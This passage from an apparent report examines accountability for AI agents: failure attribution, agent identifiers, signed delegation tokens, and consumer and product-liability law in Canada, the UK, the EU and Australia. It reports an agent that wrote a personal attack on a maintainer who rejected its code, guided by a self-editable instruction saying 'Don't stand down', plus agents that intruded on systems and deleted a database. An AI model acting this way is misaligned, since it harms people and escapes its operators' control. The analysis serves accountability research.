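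Replay is still worthwhile when the investigator can restore most of the system. Luan and colleagues reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts with replay, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the whole task.

### Cause and blame

A successful replay identifies a change that works, but the changed step may not be where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could make the task succeed.

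Neither result shows who should have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues come closer, because their rule takes into account which agent had the job of catching the mistake. But someone has to assign that job, and a list of actions may not show who did. The rule could also put an employee who hurriedly approved the payment in a moral crumple zone.

A faulty step is harder to recognise during a run than afterwards, so an investigator who finds it later has not shown that a supervisor could have recognised it at the time. Canale and Soulis also had some models monitor runs as they happened, with one chance to intervene. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved a causal repair of 45.2 points when it was told that a run had failed and could read all of it, but 30.6 on the same runs when it monitored them live.

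Failure attribution also covers only the steps in the run, but the decisions that matter most for accountability may have been made months earlier. Someone at the product builder let the search agent use undated price lists, and someone connected a payment tool that would transfer more than the invoice amount. The shop may also have chosen not to require approval for large orders. Correctly identifying the search agent as the point of failure does not show who made those choices.

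## Linking an agent to a responsible person

Investigators can trace a failure to the people behind it only if they know whose agent it was. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions turned out to be OpenAI's, and the company held their records. In February 2026, an agent whose owner was unknown published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. The person who had set up the agent and was running it came forward anonymously six days later.

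### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to one another's projects. It proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written that issue for new programmers to learn from, and matplotlib requires human involvement in new code, so he closed the proposal.

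The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words and linked to it from the closed request. The post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, and it accused him of rejecting the code out of ego and fear of competition. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

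### What a victim could learn from outside

GitHub displays much of an account's activity publicly, and a reader showed Shambaugh how to extract it. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. No single person could have typed everything it produced in that time, but the operator could have sent it an order at any point. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day when the agent was active, but the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake, because the agent often replied to other people.

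The agent ran on OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent designed to run on the user's own computer. This meant no company was running the agent as a service and could receive complaints about it. Several companies may each have held some of the information linking the agent to its operator.

| Company | Records it might have held | Why these might not be enough |
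|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email address and login records | The address may not lead to a real name |
| Google | Details of the Gmail account behind the GitHub account | The operator may have registered it under a false name |
| Model providers | Payments, prompts and replies | The operator used several, so none saw everything |
| Cloud host, if there was one | Payments and network records | The operator may have used a computer at home |

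Shambaugh could not see any of these records. He told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that finding the operator would mean subpoenaing GitHub for an email address and then subpoenaing Google. He also said he did not consider the post libellous, so he may have had no legal claim to justify a subpoena.

GitHub lets people set up "machine accounts" with a valid email address if they take responsibility for what the accounts do, the company said in The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). But it did not say whether the people responsible must answer complaints, and The Register got no reply from the Gmail address of the agent in the story.

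### The operator's statement

Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a simple way to prove control of an account while remaining anonymous.

The operator described the project as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and that they usually sent the agent only short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They did not explain why they let the agent run for another six days.

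The operator also released the instruction file that defined the agent's personality, which included the line "Don't stand down". OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when the line had appeared. A dated history of the file might have shown whether a person or the agent wrote the line. With no logs beyond GitHub's, Shambaugh could only estimate the odds. He gave a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had posed as an agent.

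The operator gave a partial explanation but faced no formal consequence. Shambaugh contrasts this with the technology site Ars Technica, which covered the incident using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. In that case readers knew whom to blame, the site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised under their own name.

### Agent identifiers

Shambaugh called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this. Researchers had already proposed ways to do this. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuous session with it. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which gives an inspector access to that aircraft's maintenance history.

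An ID of this kind has two parts. One is a unique identifier, made up of a code for the system and a code for the instance. The other is a set of attributes, which may include safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or were created by it. The company that runs the agent for its users would issue the ID, and the agent would send it with every request to a website.

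The website has to guard against three kinds of fraud. An encrypted connection prevents anyone from altering the ID on its way to the website. To stop others from forging an ID in its name, the company adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the company has to bind the ID to the messages its own agent sends.

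Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, using different AI companies. The telephone service records each caller's ID. The police get a warrant for the companies' logs and follow the links from the callers to the original agent and then to its user. The researchers concede that the police might also trace the callers through their internet addresses, in which case IDs would mainly save time.

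### Signed delegation

An ID helps a website identify an agent, but doesn't show whether anyone authorised the agent to spend money. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that covers both. Their proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used protocols. OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar application reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds to this by letting a service that the person logs in to, called an identity provider, confirm who they are.

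The proposal uses three tokens, which are small files that software can verify.

| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The identity provider, after the person logs in | Information about the person |
| Agent ID token | The identity system, after the person registers the agent | An identifier, and optionally the agent's abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The person, who signs it | The agent's task, limits and expiry time, with references to the other two tokens |

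The references can be hashes, as in an audit log. If someone moves the delegation token to another agent, the hash won't match that agent's ID token.

A website that receives a request checks that the signatures are genuine and that the three tokens belong together. It then checks that the delegation has not expired, that the person has not withdrawn it, and that the request is within its limits. To withdraw a delegation early, the person marks it as revoked at an address listed in the token, which works only if websites check that address. If a website checks only the expiry time, someone who steals a one-hour token five minutes after its issue can use it for another 55 minutes. Tokens that expire sooner reduce this risk, but the agent has to renew them more often.

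The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. South and colleagues argue that instructions in plain language are too ambiguous for this, and that an attacker may get a model to ignore them. They recommend defining which files, accounts and tools an agent may use. A person could describe the limits in ordinary words, have a model convert them into formal rules, and review the rules before signing. The researchers warn that if software asks for approval too often, people start to agree without reading.

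### One purchase through two agents

Suppose the operations manager of the online shop wants to restock kettles. She logs in and signs a delegation that lets a purchasing agent spend up to £2,200 with one supplier before Friday evening. The purchasing agent finds 100 kettles at £20 each and signs a second delegation, valid for one hour, that lets another company's agent make a single payment of up to £2,000.

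The second delegation includes a hash of the first. Before accepting the order, the supplier's website can therefore work back from the payment agent to the purchasing agent, then to the manager and the provider that confirmed her identity. It also checks that each delegation stays within the previous one:

- limit: £2,000 ≤ £2,200
- expiry: one hour from now ≤ Friday evening

If the payment agent tries to pay £2,500, the supplier's website should refuse the payment. If the supplier takes the money anyway, the shop can show that the supplier had received notice of the spending limit.

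The link to a responsible person is lost when an agent presents a less specific credential. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, warns that companies using unmodified OAuth tend to either let the agent reuse a person's token or give it a permanent key with broad powers.

| What the payment agent presents | Whom the supplier's records identify | How the manager can stop the agent |
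|---|---|---|
| The two signed delegations | The manager and both agents | Revoke one delegation |
| The manager's own password | The manager, as if she had paid in person | Change her password |
| The login for an account that five employees share | The shop, but no particular person | Change the login for all five |
| The purchasing agent's permanent key | The purchasing agent only | Replace the key, which stops both agents |

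The borrowed password makes the record misleading as well as incomplete. The manager might have to prove that she did not make a payment recorded under her name, like an operator in a moral crumple zone.

One partial remedy is to keep passwords and keys in a separate vault. The agent receives only a reference that the vault's software can use on its behalf, so the agent can't reveal them to another agent. But the supplier still needs a way to find out which agent made the request and for whom.

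### What was in use by 2026

OAuth and OpenID Connect were already widely used and could handle the simplest case, in which a person lets one agent use one service. According to South and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT Actions, which connect its models to outside services, had limited OAuth support by January 2025.

As of April 2026, the survey *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that let every service along a chain of two agents verify which person had started the chain. It also found no widely deployed token format for recording the chain. It described a relevant draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, as still at an early stage.

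Many proposals existed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists IETF drafts on agents that act for users and on passing identity between services. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies how a service could validate a delegation chain. Despite the "1.0" in its title, it was one author's proposed extension to OpenID Connect. A company that adopted it would gain little until the services its agents used adopted it too.

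Voluntary identification has had little success. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let owners verify an agent by posting from a linked Twitter account. Gizmodo's *It turns out social media for AI agents is a security nightmare* reports that owners had verified little more than 16,000 of over 1.5 million agents, about 1%. The security company Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled the network's agents, an average of 88 each, according to Fortune (2026). Moltbook also had no way to tell an agent from a person running a script.

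### What a credential cannot establish

A credential is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account, a company's internal account or a stronger digital identity. If a provider checks only that an email address works, a valid chain may lead to an invented name. Even a real name may be little use if the person lives abroad or has no money to pay for damage. A website could ask for a deposit instead. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents about $100 for each code submission. That would give a project some compensation without identifying anyone, but it would not cover serious harm and would shut out honest people who couldn't afford it.

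Operators can also avoid credentials altogether. When someone runs an open-source agent with an open-weight model on their own machine, no company can attach an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service where such operators could get one, but a malicious operator would have no reason to use it. Websites could respond by refusing or slowing down agents without IDs. MJ Rathbun's code request, comments and blog all went through GitHub, so an ID requirement there would have covered everything the agent published. The operator could still have told the agent to pose as a person, which websites find increasingly hard to detect.

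Requiring IDs everywhere would burden many harmless agents. Chan and colleagues favour limited trials, mainly for services through which agents can move large sums or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services. This seems a sensible start, though such trials might not have covered a volunteer software project.

A genuine credential can also end up with the wrong agent. Its owner may lend it, or a thief may steal it and leave an innocent person to answer for the result. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The PocketOS agent deleted a database using a genuine token that nobody had meant it to use for that purpose. A token limited to the original task would have prevented the deletion.

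Narrow limits would have helped Shambaugh less. The operator had told the agent to blog about its work, so a signed delegation would probably have included permission to publish on that blog. Software can check whether an agent may publish a post, but it has no simple rule for telling a progress report from a personal attack. Nian and colleagues point out that delegation shows who had permission to act, but that tracing who caused an outcome through several agents remains largely unsolved. A valid signature would have identified the operator as the person who let the agent publish, but it could not have shown whether they wanted the attack or whether giving the agent so much freedom was reasonable.

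### Anonymity and disclosure after harm

Linking every agent to a person would also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that websites could track an ID across sites, much as they track users with cookies, and that a long-running assistant's activity would reveal a great deal about its owner. Criminals could steal the database that connects IDs to names, and governments could demand it. Companies might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some of them. For someone who uses an agent to research an illness or criticise a government, these risks may outweigh any benefit from being traceable.

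Publicly identifying an operator can be excessive even when their agent has done harm. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. He had earlier called for operators to be traceable, and the two positions are compatible if only certain people can learn an operator's name.

Several proposals work this way. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could contain the user's identity in a form that only government authorities can read. South and colleagues describe "verifiable credentials", which let a person disclose some facts and withhold others. The kettle supplier might learn that a verified customer had authorised a payment of up to £2,000, but not the customer's name. The identity provider would keep the name and release it after a court order, much as a number plate lets the police find a car's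 owner without showing other drivers the owner's name.

This protects privacy better than a public register, but it leaves a central database that could be stolen and depends on courts being willing to order disclosure. A victim in Shambaugh's position might not get an order, since Shambaugh doubted that the post was libellous. He also told Weiss that taking a couple of years to bring someone to court would be too slow for the scale of harm that agents make possible.

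A victim could have an agent stopped without first learning who owns it. The victim could send the agent's ID to whoever issued it, and the issuer could warn the owner or suspend the credential within hours. A suspension would block the agent from every website that required a valid credential, whereas a ban by one website would leave it free to use others. The issuer would have to investigate before making a suspension permanent, because people could file false complaints to shut down a rival's agent.

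## What the law requires: Air Canada, the UK guidance and the EU rules

The operator of MJ Rathbun could stay anonymous because no company was offering the agent as a service. A customer who uses an airline's chatbot or a shop's refund agent knows which company to complain to, but may have to argue about whether that company is responsible for what its software did. A Canadian tribunal and the British consumer regulator have both concluded that it is, and neither needed to know how the software worked.

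### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. But Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, as stated on a web page linked from the chatbot's answer, and the two sides could not agree on a refund.

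Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which hears British Columbia claims of up to C$5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot, not me*. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

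Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. Rivers still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, noting that it could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Evidence of careful testing might have given the airline a better defence on this point.

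Moffatt's main evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which they had emailed to Air Canada in February 2023. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt did not need a technical log, because the harmful statement had appeared on their own screen.

Air Canada's failure to produce records counted against it. Moffatt said that in a phone call an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The airline denied all of Moffatt's allegations but offered no other figure, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that any evidence it held would not have helped its case. The airline also relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, and lost that argument too.

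Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Two sums in the decision are wrong by $10 each, and by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

The case has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information. If an agent had paid the refund itself, a tribunal might have had to decide whether the airline could reclaim money it had never meant to pay.

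### What the British regulator expects

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a similar view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which would be £300,000 for a shop with sales of £3 million a year, and may have to compensate customers.

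The document is guidance on existing law, so it creates no new duties, and a court could interpret the law differently. But it shows fairly clearly what the CMA would look for in an investigation. Businesses should test an agent and correct its faults before using it, check its performance regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. They should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions.

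Refunds are one of the guidance's examples. The £4,000 payment for a broken kettle would probably not concern the CMA, because the customer gained from it, but a wrongly refused claim might. The shop has instructed the agent to refund damaged goods within 30 days. Suppose a customer's kettle develops a fault on day 40. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, she has usually lost her initial right to return faulty goods for a full refund, but she may still be entitled to a repair or replacement. If the agent tells her that the shop can do nothing, it misleads her about her rights.

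A test with a 40-day-old kettle would probably have revealed this fault. Monitoring complaints might not, because a customer who believes the agent's answer has no reason to complain. The CMA says someone with appropriate experience should also regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If 5% of exchanges contain the mistake, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 0.5% contain it, the chance falls to 22%. The shop could improve its chances by having the reviewer read mainly refused claims.

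Once the shop finds the mistake, the CMA expects it to correct the agent's instructions or the surrounding process quickly, especially if many customers or vulnerable people are affected. Cooley's *AI Agents and Consumer Law* points out that the correction would not excuse the earlier refusals. To find and compensate those customers, the shop would need a record of what the agent told each one.

The guidance does not mention audit trails, but *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the research that the CMA published on the same day, does. It describes an imaginary agent that manages a consumer's shopping and subscriptions, and suggests "strong audit logs" to show that the business acted swiftly on problems. It also suggests making clear who is liable if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions.

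### From the deployer to the designer

In the refund example, the shop has to answer to the CMA, even if the product builder wrote the faulty instructions. The customer can hold one obvious company responsible without investigating the supply chain. But the shop may be unable to inspect or repair the agent.

The shop can pass responsibility back to the builder mainly through their contract. Cooley advises businesses not to assume that a supplier has built in compliance with consumer law, and to seek contractual commitments where possible. The shop might require the builder to test for particular legal errors, tell the shop about changes to the agent, supply logs on request and pay for losses caused by the agent's mistakes. A large retailer could probably negotiate such terms, but a small shop may have to accept the builder's standard contract, which may disclaim liability in the way Nissenbaum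 criticised in 1996.

Two parliamentary committees see weaknesses in British law on responsibility for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* states that the laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when it is deployed, which leaves responsibility with its users rather than its designers. It adds that regulators have no power to test systems before release or to stop a dangerous one. A House of Commons committee listed poor liability arrangements and poor routes to redress among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

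The committees are right that a fine on the shop gives the model developer little direct reason to improve its model. The developer may have a commercial reason to do so if enough shops change supplier after a fine, but the shops would need to know which supplier's agent was at fault.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places duties directly on designers, although its record-keeping duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, which for most agents would be the product builder. Five articles cover records, monitoring and incidents.

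| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse information about the system's performance after sale |
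| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that make a system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale, but the Act sets a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, lists the items: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who oversaw the result. The builder of any other high-risk agent has to work out what an investigator would need.

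Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only logs under the provider's control. If the agent runs on the deployer's own computers, the provider may hold no logs, and the deployer's duty under Article 26 matters more. Six months of logs would have been enough for OpenAI's search for the Medicare intrusion, which produced an internal record in less than two months. Six months may be too short for a legal claim, which a victim can bring years later.

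Article 72 requires providers to monitor their AI systems actively rather than wait for complaints. aai-institute's *Record keeping* quotes the Act's definition of post-market monitoring, which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience of its systems in use. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter a great deal when one company's agent passes work to another's.

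Article 73 covers incidents that lead to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The 15-day maximum falls to 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports go to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, so a victim may still not hear about it directly.

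### The postponed dates

Most of these duties have yet to take effect. The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, on 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Before the amendment, the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August.

Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that other EU laws regulate must comply from 2 August 2028. The Society for Computers and Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* includes lifts and toys among these products. Matthias's self-adjusting lift might still not be covered,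 because software that only schedules journeys may not count as a safety component.

The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later part, but they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed. Providers will therefore probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

### Agents outside the high-risk rules

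Even after these dates, the rules will not cover most of the agents described so far. A shop's refund agent is not in any of the listed high-risk fields, and neither is a general coding agent such as Claude Code or Replit's. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which an individual ran to submit code and write a blog, would normally fall outside them too.

The agent that entered the Medicare portal acted in Australia, but it would also be excluded because the Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. This spares researchers from paperwork for every experiment. The Act does impose separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents to the Commission.

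The classification depends on how an organisation uses the agent. If the shop has its general-purpose office agent rank job applicants, it is using the agent in a high-risk field, recruitment. By giving the agent this new purpose, the shop may become its provider, with all the provider's duties. That makes sense because the shop controls the new use, and the original builder may not know about it. But Article 12 requires logging, which the shop probably cannot add to another company's software.

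### Software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers many more agents because it is not limited to the high-risk categories. It is due to apply, through each member state's own laws, to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not apply in Britain.

Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the maker's servers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

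This liability falls on designers. The victim can claim from the product's manufacturer and, in many cases, from the manufacturer of a defective component. A model developer could therefore be liable for a defective model inside another company's agent. Neither company can exclude liability to the victim in its terms of service, so the disclaimers that worried Nissenbaum would have no effect on such a claim.

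The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses, and property and data that people use only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. Lemkin could not have used it to recover the cost of losing a business database, and the shop could not use it to reclaim £4,000 from the product builder. Both would have to rely on a contract or other national law.

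### A claim when the maker has no log

Suppose a woman in Dublin buys a subscription to an agent that controls her household appliances. One night it switches on an empty kettle, and the resulting fire does €8,000 of damage to her kitchen. A notification on her phone shows that the agent turned the kettle on at 02:14. She sues the agent's maker, which has kept only daily totals of the agent's actions.

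She first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The notification and a fire service report would probably be enough. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The maker replies that it has no record of why the agent acted.

The directive gives her several ways to have the court presume that the agent was defective.

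| Ground for the presumption | How it applies to the kettle |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | Uncertain, because the maker cannot disclose a log that it never had |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A missing logging function could count if the law required one, but a household agent is probably not high-risk |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Her notification may be enough if she never asked for the kettle to be on |
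| Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and a defect is likely | The missing log makes the difficulty easier to show, but she still needs evidence that a defect is likely |

The first ground may disappoint claimants, because the maker only has to disclose evidence that it has. A company that never recorded anything could therefore be in a better position than one that kept a log and refused to hand it over, though courts have not yet settled this. Courts would probably have much less sympathy for a company that deleted the log after hearing of the fire.

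She has a better chance with the third and fourth grounds. If the court accepts either one, it can also presume that the defect caused the fire, provided fires are typical of such a defect. The maker may then try to rebut the presumptions by arguing that she had scheduled the kettle herself and forgotten, or that someone else in the house had turned it on through the app. A log of the agent's instructions would settle both points, but the maker has none. It could still blame the kettle's safety cut-out, but if both products were defective, she could claim the full amount from either manufacturer.

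She would therefore probably win, and the missing log would have hurt the maker more than it helped. Without the notification, she might have had only a burnt kettle and a suspicion, and the court might have found her claim too weak to order any disclosure. As in Moffatt's case, a simple record that the customer has can determine whether a claim gets started.

Another defence that matters for AI lets the maker escape liability, in most cases, if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The maker's own failure to look is therefore no excuse. It is unclear how courts will treat a fault that a known method could find, but only with millions of tests. Matthias would probably call such a fault unforeseeable, but a court could reply that the maker knew faults of that general kind were possible.

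A victim normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to claim generally expires ten years after the product went on the market. Even a provider of a high-risk system that deleted its logs after the required six months could face a claim long afterwards. Makers therefore have reason to preserve the records of a session as soon as a customer reports harm.

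### Australia's recommendation 22

The parliamentary committee that investigated AI in Australia, partly in response to the Medicare breach, published its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely's summary in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026), the committee's recommendation 22 is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible.

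For the refund agent, this points to the shop, which would otherwise have employed someone to do the work. The recommendation closely resembles the British guidance and leaves open much the same question about the product builder and the model developer. Piper Alderman notes that the report's 46 recommendations do not change the law.

Other Australian proposals are aimed at developers. The committee wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents and would stop regulators from using certain compulsory disclosures to impose penalties. This protection may encourage companies to report early. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish a company based on what they found, though they could have trouble proving that they found their evidence without using the company's report.

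The Australian government has accepted the findings of its separate review of the Medicare breach. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make incident reporting compulsory and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that the government will also consider a new criminal offence for developers who create a model that does harm without having taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Evidence of testing and monitoring would then be central to a developer's defence.

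### Paperwork and proof

Many lawmakers worry that record-keeping duties will burden small companies without making anyone safer. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* reports that the EU amended the AI Act partly to reduce administrative work. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants new duties for AI but says they should not unjustifiably burden businesses, particularly small and medium-sized ones, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

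Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, argues that detailed records of who authorised a low-stakes agent would be "governance theatre". He thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that summarises documents or books meetings. He would require better records once an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. The refund agent does all three, even in a small shop.

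Storing the records would cost a small shop very little. The larger costs are working out what the law requires, writing the documents that show compliance, and paying someone to review the records. A shop with five employees may have nobody qualified to do this work.

Those costs fall if the product builder does most of the work, because it can design one logging system for a thousand shops that would each struggle to add their own. The AI Act likewise requires the provider to build the logging, while the deployer mainly has to keep the logs it controls. For most breaches, the Act also caps fines on smaller companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A builder with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €60,000.

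Victims often cannot prove a case from their own evidence. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, witnesses told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people may not know that AI was involved in a decision about them, and that those who do know may lack the information to challenge it. Moffatt could save a screenshot because the chatbot addressed them directly. But a job applicant whom an agent ranks last sees only a rejection, and the evidence of how the agent ranked the others is in the employer's or the provider's logs.

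This argument supports requiring records of consequential actions, but not every document a regulator could ask for. A risk assessment copied from a template would give the job applicant little help. A dated record of the criteria the agent received, the information it used and the person who approved its ranking could support her claim or show that it had no basis. Blocking harmful actions can also reduce the need for proof. In a demonstration that Neely describes, ServiceNow software stopped an agent from issuing a $40 refund because it was only allowed to issue refunds under $25.

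Lawmakers could let companies choose which records to keep, and let courts presume against a company when important records are missing. The adverse inference against Air Canada and the EU's presumptions both work partly this way. This approach would spare the makers of harmless agents most of the paperwork, but it helps only people who know that an agent harmed them and are willing to bring a claim. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing Air Canada for $812.02. Other passengers who received the same advice may have given up much sooner, and only a review of the chatbot's records could have identified them.
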